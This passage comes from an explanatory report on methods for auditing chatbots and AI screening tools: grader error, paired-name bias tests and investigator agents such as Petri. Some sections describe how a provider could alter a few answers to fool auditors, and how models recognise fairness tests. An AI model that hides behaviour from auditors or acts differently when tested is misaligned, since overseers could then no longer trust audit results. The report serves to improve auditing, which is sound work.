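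A newer test gave more favorable results. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Each question rested on a false claim spread by China, Iran or Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. Every chatbot recognized that the claim was false. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that, overall, the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. But a chatbot that answered all 30 questions correctly could still fail on almost 10% of such questions, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

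Other auditors ask a few questions many times. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and several models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Daily repetition shows whether a chatbot changes its answers, but it adds little precision to an error rate. If the correlation between repeated answers to the same question is 0.8, 70 days of answers to 22 questions give only about as much precision as 27 independent answers.

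The highest failure rate comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Experts judged 12,542 answers that four chatbots gave to 3,136 prompts, and found flaws in 90% of the answers about the US midterm elections. An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly toward one party or cited an outlet controlled by a foreign state. A definition this broad can produce a very high rate from less common problems. For example, if the three flaws occurred independently and each affected 54% of answers, about 90% of answers would have at least one. Auditors should therefore publish their grading rules and a separate rate for each criterion.

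### When the grader makes mistakes

A measured failure rate also depends on the grader, whether that is a person or a language model. Let s be the share of real failures the grader catches and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is t, the grader flags a fraction s × t + f × (1 − t) of all answers. Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

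Suppose a grader flags 90% of wrong answers, 5% of right ones, and 20% of answers overall. The corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 17.6%. The correction is modest when errors are this common.

When failures are rare, a grader's false flags can outnumber them. Suppose 10,000 replies have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and a good grader catches 90% of bad replies (s = 90%) and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (f = 1%). The grader catches 9 of the 10 bad replies but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 good ones. Only about 8% of the 109 flags are real failures, and the observed failure rate of 1.09% is about eleven times the true rate.

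The formula corrects this, since (0.0109 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) is 0.1%, but only if the auditor knows f almost exactly. If the auditor assumes f is 1% when it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, twice the truth. If f is 0.9%, the corrected rate is negative. To measure f to within 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need about 38,000 answers that people had already confirmed as good. Even with f known perfectly, chance variation in a sample of 10,000 leaves an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.23 percentage points, more than twice the rate the auditor is trying to measure.

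Rereading the flagged answers works much better. At 30 seconds each, a person can check 109 in under an hour. That leaves nine confirmed failures in 10,000 replies, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.17% for the failure rate. Dividing the rate by s, the share of failures the grader catches, corrects for the ones it missed. To estimate s, the auditor can run the grader on answers already known to be bad. If it catches 90 out of 100, s is probably between 83% and 94%. Bad answers written for this purpose may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate of s too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

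The broadcasters in the EBU audit did something similar, with project teams reviewing every significant issue the journalists had reported. Such a review removes false alarms but cannot recover errors the journalists missed. If it removed all the false alarms and the journalists had caught 90% of the real issues, the true rate would be 50% rather than the reported 45%.

Grading errors cause more trouble when an auditor compares groups. Let s be the share of bad answers the grader flags, and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags. If s and f are the same for both groups, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by s − f, so a real gap looks smaller. If they differ, the errors can create a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers in English and 3% in Welsh. A chatbot that makes no mistakes in either language will then look two percentage points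 worse in Welsh. An auditor therefore has to measure s and f separately for each group.

### Gaps between groups in unmatched data

Some comparisons need no grading. If a system makes yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can compare how often each group gets a yes. The difference is the demographic-parity gap, which *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability of a positive decision for people in one group minus the probability for people in the other.

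With positive rates p₁ and p₀ in samples of n₁ and n₀ people, the standard error of the gap is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀). Suppose an auditor sends a recruitment tool the résumés of 200 men and 200 women, and it shortlists 46% of the men and 38% of the women. The gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 4.9. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the tool might favor men heavily or not at all. With 5,000 résumés from each group, which would use the reference auditor's whole budget, the interval for the same gap would run from about 6 to 10 points.

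The precision of an estimated gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 résumés came from women, the margin of error would grow from 1.9 points to 3.2. An auditor who can choose the sample should therefore include equal numbers from each group. When the positive rates are near 50%, an auditor needs about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The reference auditor's budget covers three tests of that size.

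Collecting the data may cost more than the queries, because the auditor needs thousands of realistic résumés and has to know which group each person belongs to. Interpreting the gap is harder still, because the men in the sample may have had more relevant experience than the women, which could produce a gap even if the tool ignored gender. Equal shortlisting rates can also hide discrimination if the women were better qualified. Paired prompts remove this problem by changing only one detail of the same application. Unmatched data instead shows how the system's decisions differ between groups among the people who actually apply.

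### Choosing queries that narrow the uncertainty

Random sampling uses many queries on inputs that reveal little about the gap. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which picks more informative inputs. BAFA is designed for systems that return scores, such as a filter that rates how toxic a comment is.

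BAFA measures how well such a system ranks each group's texts. For a toxicity filter, the usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If it is 0.90 for comments about men and 0.76 for comments about women, the gap is 0.14.

The auditor starts with a large pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are known, and queries the system on a small sample of them. BAFA then trains two surrogates, small language models that imitate the system. Both must reproduce the observed scores to within a set tolerance, but one is trained to maximize the gap between groups and the other to minimize it. The true gap should lie between these two extremes, and BAFA takes the midpoint as its estimate. Next, it finds the texts on which the surrogates disagree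 most and queries the real system on those. The new scores narrow the range of possible gaps. BAFA repeats the process until the range is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group. They tested both methods on two systems, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts, and counted the queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target. The first system was a hate-speech detector in which they had planted a gap of about 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies and gave a confidence score.

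| System | Target error | Stratified sampling | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

At the stricter target, BAFA used 41 times fewer queries on the hate-speech detector but only five times fewer on GPT-4.1-mini. One likely reason is that its surrogates were more similar to the detector. They were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the detector was a retrained BERT. GPT-4.1-mini is much larger and works differently, and BAFA did worse on it than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The two tests also used different data and had gaps of different sizes, so similarity may not explain the whole difference. Hartmann and colleagues say the method works best when the surrogate is similar to the audited system,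 although replacing BERT with a smaller related model made little difference.

The mismatch also affects how far an auditor can trust the interval. The researchers could calculate the true gap and see when the error fell below the target, but a real auditor has to rely on the distance between the two surrogates. The true gap lay inside BAFA's interval more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the surrogate and the system have different designs. The true gap for GPT-4.1-mini was also only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

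For the reference auditor, the savings would rarely justify the extra work. BAFA saved about 1,400 queries on GPT-4.1-mini, which would cost less than $4 at the GPT-6.1 Sol price. But the auditor has to retrain two surrogates in every round, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the computing time conflicts with their aim of helping auditors with few resources. BAFA also needs a labeled pool before it starts. It makes more sense when queries are scarce. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 queries per three hours on chat websites. At that pace, 1,748 queries take 35 hours and 340 take about seven. The difference would matter to an auditor who wanted to repeat the test for a dozen groups after every update.

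### When the provider treats auditors differently

All these estimates assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A provider that recognizes an auditor's queries could handle them differently. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run those searches itself, and deleted the ads they turned up. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam ads than they otherwise would have. A company can do this even if its model cannot recognize a test, which is a separate problem.

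Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider who knows the audit queries may need to change only a few answers to hide a gap between groups, especially if one group is small. To catch this, the auditor can mix in check queries, for which it already knows the system's normal answer, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. If the provider changes m of the n answers in the audit, the probability that at least one of k check queries exposes it is

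1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognize a check query as one. Suppose q is 0.8 and the provider changes 2 answers out of 400. Five check queries have only a 2% chance of exposing it, and 50 have an 18% chance. If the provider has to change 20 answers, 50 check queries expose it 87% of the time. Check queries are therefore good at catching extensive manipulation, but a small gap can be hidden with too few changes for them to find.

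The formula also assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Chatbots often don't, and Wang and colleagues found differences between chat websites and APIs but no sign of deception. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of deception by a chatbot's provider. The auditor would have to send each check query several times through both the website and the API and compare how often each answer appears.

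In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an audit in which the provider cannot tell which of its decisions the auditor checks. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The provider records its decision on every one and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves those decisions through private information retrieval, which lets someone look up database entries without the database's owner learning which ones. Each lookup takes about a millisecond for a small database. The provider can still falsify its records, but it has to do so across the whole candidate set.

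The researchers calculated the effect of this on three datasets for a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap. For racial differences in the COMPAS reoffending data, the number of changed answers rose from 39 to 156, and the probability that 50 check queries would expose the provider rose from 68% to 90%. For gender differences in credit-card defaults, the probability of exposure rose from 20% to 36%. It stayed below 3% for a dataset of hateful posts in which the smaller language group made up 8% of the candidates.

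These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. The calculation assumes that the provider wants to be confident of passing, and the reported numbers of changes match a provider that erases its entire gap in case the sample is unlucky. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could erase only half the gap. It would then change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check queries would be no more likely to expose it.

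The proposal also needs the provider's cooperation, so it suits a regulator with legal powers better than a journalist or a charity. An auditor without such powers can avoid announcing the audit, use realistic questions, and send some of them through ordinary customer accounts. These steps make the queries harder for the provider to single out, but they don't prove that it treated the auditor like any other customer.

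## Paired prompts: does changing a name change the answer?

In a paired audit, the auditor sends a system the same application twice and changes only one attribute, usually the applicant's name. If a recruitment tool shortlists Greg Baker and rejects Jamal Washington on the same résumé, experience can't explain the difference, as it could if the auditor had compared unmatched groups of applicants.

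Most pairs get the same decision for both names, and they carry no information about which group the tool favors. Only the pairs with different decisions do. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first group's applicant gets a yes, and c the number in which only the second group's applicant does. For n pairs, the gap between the groups is (b − c)/n. If the name makes no difference, each differing pair is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

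χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names make no difference, an auditor who reports an effect whenever χ² exceeds 3.84 will be wrong about 5% of the time. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 942 get the same decision for both names, 40 favor the White name and 18 favor the Black name. The gap is 2.2 percentage points and χ² is 21²/58, or about 7.6, so the auditor reports an effect.

The number of pairs needed for 80% power depends on the gap d and on ψ, the share of pairs with different decisions:

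n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

Since d² is usually tiny compared with ψ, the number of pairs needed is close to 7.84 × ψ/d². Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. If the share of pairs that differ doubles but the gap stays the same, the auditor needs twice as many pairs.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the counts needed to apply this formula to real models. In the study, 14 language models screened job applicants with distinctively White or Black names, using 24,024 pairs per model. The table covers the eight models with gaps significant at the 1% level. A positive gap favors White names.

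| Model | Gap (percentage points) | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | 1,300 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 5.9% | 1,800 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | 4,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 5.6% | 4,100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% | 6,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 9.2% | 6,700 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 3.8% | 8,000 |

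The reference auditor can afford 5,000 pairs, enough for the first five models but not the last three. The gaps for Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 are almost the same size, but Claude Haiku 4.5 needs many more pairs because its decisions differed more often.

An unpaired test compares separate groups of applications, so differences between the applications add noise. If a tool approves half of all applicants, detecting a 2.12-point gap takes about 8,700 applications per group, or 17,400 queries instead of 2,000. Pairing saves fewer queries when approval rates are far from 50%. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, and at that rate an unpaired test needs about 2,850 applications per group. Gemma-4-31B approved 53%, and an unpaired test would need about 87,000 per group to detect its smaller gap.

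Pairing also reduces the problem of grouped prompts. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, but whatever makes a posting easy or hard affects both applications in a pair and mostly cancels out. When they allowed for the grouping, the 95% interval for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was 1.8 to 2.4 points, almost the same as if the pairs had been independent.

### Fourteen models and a change of direction

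Gao and colleagues modeled their audit on a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found a 1.6-point gap in favor of White names. Gao's team constructed four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender. The team showed each model one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

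GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favored White names. Of the 13 later models, seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more leaned the same way, but their results were not statistically significant after correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

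The researchers suggest that the reversal came from changes in how companies train models after they first learn from text. The gaps are well established for these models and this prompt, but the claim about model generations is weaker because it relies on a single 2023 model. The later models also don't follow a smooth trend. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black names, while Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no clear gap. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, favored Black names by 1.6 points. An auditor therefore can't infer a product's bias from its model's release date.

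GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although the prompt and the job postings were the same. This difference is more than five times as large as any gap between names in the study, and the paper does not explain it. It need not bias those gaps, because each was measured within a single comparison, but an auditor who saw such a jump would want to know what had changed.

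Many hiring tools write a summary for a recruiter instead of making the decision, so testing one-word answers also leaves much of a real hiring process untested. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly a million résumé summaries from four models, changing only the applicant's name. The factual sentences hardly changed, and average sentiment differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job sometimes changed considerably with the name, especially in the open models. No group consistently gained or lost. When a language model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these differences made the decisions less stable. McNemar's test would miss this kind of harm, because roughly as many pairs would favor one group as the other.

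Gao and colleagues also turned off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always output the most probable next token. They describe the decisions as deterministic. Products often use other settings, under which a model may accept an applicant on one attempt and reject the same applicant on the next.

### When the answer changes by itself

Some paired audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changed. This rate means little unless the auditor knows how often the decision changes when the name stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues call that second rate the instability floor (*Instability Floors*, 2026). They ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases without changing anything, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient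 to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

Setting the temperature to zero removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they reached through an API still gave different answers across runs in 22 of 960 comparisons. Some of the differing pairs in the hiring audit may therefore also be noise.

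A model can favor one name even when its flip rate is close to the floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for yes-or-no decisions, the expected flip rate equals the average floor for the two names plus the square of the difference between their approval probabilities. Suppose a borderline applicant has a 45% chance of approval under one name and 55% under the other. Sending the application twice under the same name produces different decisions 49.5% of the time. Changing the name raises this only to 50.5%, so an auditor who only counts flips will hardly notice the 10-point gap. The direction of the flips reveals it. In 1,000 such pairs, about 303 favor one name and 203 the other, which gives a χ² of about 19.

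McNemar's test is therefore valid even if the auditor sends each application only once under each name. Noise doesn't raise the test's false-alarm rate, but it increases ψ and so the number of pairs needed. A majority vote over five runs reduced the first model's floor by 39%, but it takes five times as many queries. As with rare failures, new applications are usually more useful than repeats, unless the auditor wants to know whether a name affects one particular application.

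### Rating, ranking and list position

Earlier audits disagree about the direction of bias, sometimes for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposed that question format could explain this. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and gave them to 14 models in several formats. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When the models ranked several requests together, this advantage disappeared, and requests with Asian names came 0.067 places behind those with White names.

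Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among the people asking for help. When the requests differed only in the name, the typical model divided the money equally every time. In a disguised version, the requests described different situations, and Lukk rotated the names so that no race got better stories than another. The average gap between White and other names was $36 in the first version and $121 in the disguised one. Part of that increase may be noise, because the figure is an average of absolute gaps. Chance variation pushes such an average above zero even without bias, and a model that always splits the money equally shows no chance variation.

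In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B. For each field, they paired each of 12 invented applications with 40 names. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. The main test, fixed before data collection, was whether the difference between Black and White names in hiring changed direction between rating and ranking.

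None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They covered three fields, three formats and four group contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men). Job applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half Lukk's figure, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This estimate was too uncertain to remain significant after the correction, but it does not suggest that the effect is exactly zero.

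To test how small a disparity they could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured the 0.50 disparity as 0.48 and the 0.25 disparity as 0.19, but for 0.10 and 0.05 the intervals included zero. The largest ranking penalty Lukk had reported was 0.067 places, so this test does not show that the audit could have detected it. After seeing their first hiring results, they collected 12,000 more ranked positions and could then rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. The smallest penalty they could reliably detect was 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported remains possible in both. They also let the models give ties, and acknowledge that part of Lukk's reversal might come from forcing models to choose an order.

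The order of the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference. The first candidate listed gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on ranking was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference could still be due to chance. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and also found that the order of presentation changed which of two résumés a model chose. It found little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did.

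Another problem with comparing identical applications side by side is that models recognize the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what it was for. Answering in free text, the models described 89% of the groups that differed only in name as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised groups and none of the single applications. When the question was multiple-choice, listing "a test of fairness" as an option apparently led the models to choose it, since they did so for 70% of the disguised groups and 74% of groups with no demographic difference.

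The models also ranked all the candidates equally in every group that differed only in name. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, which suggests that they were not recognizing a bias test and hiding a preference. Lukk had found that models rarely split money equally between people whose hardship had different causes, and took this as a sign that equal splitting was specific to race and gender. The hobby result is a better comparison, because a hobby has no bearing on a job application, while the cause of someone's hardship can be relevant to who should get help. Still, a format in which every candidate ties cannot reveal bias. An auditor can avoid ties and the position effect by sending the two applications in separate conversations, as Gao and colleagues did.

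Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a bias that their own study had created. When they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. But the schedule for this part had assigned Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. Once the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to about 0.01 points. Auditors who analyze only part of their data need to check that each group still has the same applications.

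### Why both hiring audits can be right

Gao and colleagues found a gap in most of the models they tested, while Vohra and Ravikiran found none that remained significant after correction. These results conflict less than they seem to, because in both studies the differences for recent models were small and, if anything, tended to favor Black names. Four of the five models in the later study gave slightly higher hiring ratings to applications with Black names.

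The two studies have only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B, and Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their results over five models. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favored Black names by 1.04 points. If it did the same in the later study and the other four models had no gap, the average would be about 0.2 points in favor of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for yes-or-no hiring decisions just includes that value, running from 0.5 points in favor of White names to 0.2 points in favor of Black names. An average over several models is therefore a poor way to check the one that a particular employer uses.

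The applications differed too. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 different candidate profiles, so many were probably borderline, where a name can change the decision. The later study had 12 job applications, each with many names. Its five models made 600 yes-or-no hiring decisions about candidates with Black names, and the measured gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. Most of the 12 applications were probably clear acceptances or rejections. The narrow interval therefore shows that names hardly mattered for these 12 applications, but it tells us much less about borderline applicants in general.

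### A name is only one cue

Both hiring audits used names to signal race and gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with three other cues: dialect, previous conversations with the user, and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". The researchers sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender.

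This gave nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of them, two cues produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions, and the same was true for gender. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favorable answers with some cues and less favorable answers with others. The researchers used the direction shown by most cues as the reference. An audit with a single cue would have reached the opposite conclusion 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. Names rarely went against the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine racial comparisons. Because the majority may be wrong, these figures measure disagreement between cues, not how often an audit is wrong.

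Names may be a weak signal because models often do not connect them with race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with distinctively Black first names as Black in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. When the user's race was stated explicitly, it did so in 99%. GPT-5.2 also recommended asking for about $1,200 more in salary when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, but the race the cue was meant to signal had no reliable effect of its own. An audit that finds no gap between names may therefore provide little evidence of how a model treats an applicant whose race is obvious from the rest of a résumé. Full names, which both hiring audits used, may be a stronger signal than first names.

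Dialect has the opposite weakness, because it changes more than the user's apparent race. OLMo-2, a fully open model, never classified users writing in African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It may have responded to the wording itself. This can still harm people who write that way, but it is a different problem from treating people differently because of their race. The researchers recommend using several cues that real users would give and reporting the results for each separately.

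### How one name or an easy case can mislead

Broad paired audits have become cheap. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations. They gave the models descriptions of people in pain, varying the patient's race and sex, and had them rate the pain and decide whether to give opioids. The 37,440 responses from paid APIs cost $14.68 in total.

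None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient remained statistically significant after correction for the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within one model, and all six favored Black patients. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and in a first study with six cases, the researchers could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

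In that first study, one model appeared to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. The study used two White male names, and the other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used Greg Baker alone, they might have reported a racial difference that was actually a reaction to one name. The 5% false-alarm rate of McNemar's test does not account for this mistake, because sending more pairs with the same name only makes the model's reaction to that name easier to detect.

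The choice of cases can also hide a bias. Young and Matthews first included the patient's own pain rating in each description, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Because the prompt already contained the answer, the patient's identity had little chance to affect it. Later, nine of 17 configurations offered opioids to the White male patient at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for a higher rate with any other patient.

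Six cases are also too few for a firm result. Even if all six differed in the same direction, the two-sided p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for seven comparisons. Repeating each case more times would not change this.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the White male patient ranged from 6% to 93%. Even two copies of the same model, Gemma 3 12B, differed by about 25 percentage points. One was compressed and ran on the researchers' own computer, while the other was a higher-precision copy behind an API, with different software and a different prompt format. An auditor therefore can't assume that the results of a paired audit of one copy hold for another.

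### What a defensible small audit contains

A small audit should start with one main question, such as whether a particular screening tool approves applicants with White and Black names equally often. The auditor writes it down before collecting data and corrects for any further comparisons. The output should be what the real product produces. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the average score within pairs instead of using McNemar's test. The reference auditor could divide 10,000 queries like this:

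| Purpose | Pairs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot to find borderline applications | – | 1,000 |
| Main comparison of names | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Same application and same name, sent twice | 500 | 1,000 |
| Same name, with a relevant qualification removed | 500 | 1,000 |
| A second cue, such as membership of a Black professional association | 500 | 1,000 |

The pilot identifies applications that the tool sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects. The main comparison should include hundreds of these. The gap measured on these borderline applications will probably be larger than the gap among all applicants, so the report has to state how the auditor chose the applications.

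Each group needs many names, perhaps 20 or more, and every application should appear equally often with names from each group. The auditor sends the two versions in separate conversations and in random order. If the product compares candidates side by side, the auditor has to rotate the candidates' positions and use applications that differ in content.

Sending the same application twice under the same name measures the instability floor, which is how much the tool's answers vary when nothing has changed. Removing a qualification checks whether the tool responds to something that should matter. If it approves just as many applicants without a required license, finding no difference between names is weak evidence that it treats them equally. If the second cue is membership of a professional association, the control should list membership of another one, so that the two versions differ only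 in what the association suggests about race.

If 5% of pairs get different decisions, the main comparison has 80% power to detect a gap of about 1.1 percentage points. The test of the second cue, with 500 pairs, has that power only for gaps of about 2.8 points or more. The auditor should publish both detectable gaps along with b, c, the observed gap d and its 95% interval, d ± 1.96√((ψ − d²)/n). If the main comparison finds no gap, that interval is plus or minus 0.8 points. The auditor can then say that any average gap is probably smaller than 0.8 points for these applications and names in the version of the tool tested, but not that the tool is unbiased.

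## Searching for unknown problems by open-ended probing

The methods so far start from a known question, such as whether a tool treats two names the same way, but often nobody yet knows what is wrong with a system. In open-ended probing, the auditor talks to the system, notices something odd, guesses the pattern behind it, and tests the guess.

Measuring a known failure mainly takes enough queries, but finding an unknown one also requires guessing which inputs might trigger it. Suppose a chatbot criticizes essays fairly unless the writer works for one particular company, whose staff it only praises. An auditor could submit 10,000 essays from ordinary students and see nothing unusual. The rule of three would then give a low upper bound on the rate of undeserved praise for students, but no bound for the company's staff.

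The chance of finding an unknown problem is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the auditor sends the right kind of prompt, that the behavior then appears, and that the auditor recognizes it. If these are 40%, 90% and 50%, the auditor succeeds 18% of the time. Repeating the same prompt raises only the second probability. The first depends on how varied the prompts are, and the third on how well the auditor reads the replies.

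### How an investigator agent works

An investigator agent is a language model set to question another model to find out what is wrong with it. It forms a hypothesis, writes prompts to test it, reads the replies, follows up on anything odd, and reports its conclusions. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of this loop.

The auditor gives Petri a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. In one example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed has the investigating model play a person at the start of a manic episode who wants support for reckless plans. The investigating model invents the person, writes a system prompt for the target (the model under audit), and sends an opening message. The user it invents has been awake for two days and wants help with a plan to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night.

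The investigating model then reads the reply and decides what to do next. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the investigator can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a milder request, such as help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the investigator keeps a record of the abandoned exchange, so it can compare the two replies. Black-box access is enough for this if the API has customers resend the conversation with each message, because the investigator can leave out the part it wants to undo.

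After up to 30 turns, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 qualities, such as flattery or deception, citing the messages that support each score. It also scores the quality of the audit, since an implausible scenario or a conversation stuck in a loop reveals little about the target. A person then reads the most worrying transcripts and decides whether they show a real problem.

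### Petri and Bloom in practice

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out. Meridian Labs has since updated it to at least version 3.0.9. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, and users can write their own.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* estimates that a full run takes a few hours but gives no price. A run of 170 conversations with 30 turns each requires 5,100 replies from the target, about half the reference auditor's 10,000 queries. However, every turn resends the conversation so far. If each turn adds 500 tokens, one conversation uses about 230,000 input tokens, compared with 9,000 for 30 separate short queries. At the token prices used earlier, the replies would cost roughly $87 with GPT-6.1 Sol as the target.

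The investigating model costs more because it also reprocesses its instructions and its own reasoning. If it starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and writes 1,000 tokens per turn, a full run costs roughly $400 with GPT-6.1 Sol in all three roles, or roughly $1,300 with Claude Fable 5.2 as investigator and judge. Many providers discount repeated input, which would lower both figures. Saving money on the investigator is risky because Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* names a weak investigator as the most common cause of disappointing audits.

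Reading the results takes longer than producing them. Each transcript in this example has about 11,000 words and takes about 45 minutes to read. Reading all 170 would take about 128 hours, but the reference auditor has 80, so the auditor depends on the judge to pick the transcripts worth reading.

Petri also explores only the situations that its seeds describe, so people still have to think of those situations. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), brainstorming behaviors and scenarios takes up most of the time its researchers spend on seeds. The researchers also warn that absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many seeds invite a given behavior. Comparing two models on the same seeds is more informative.

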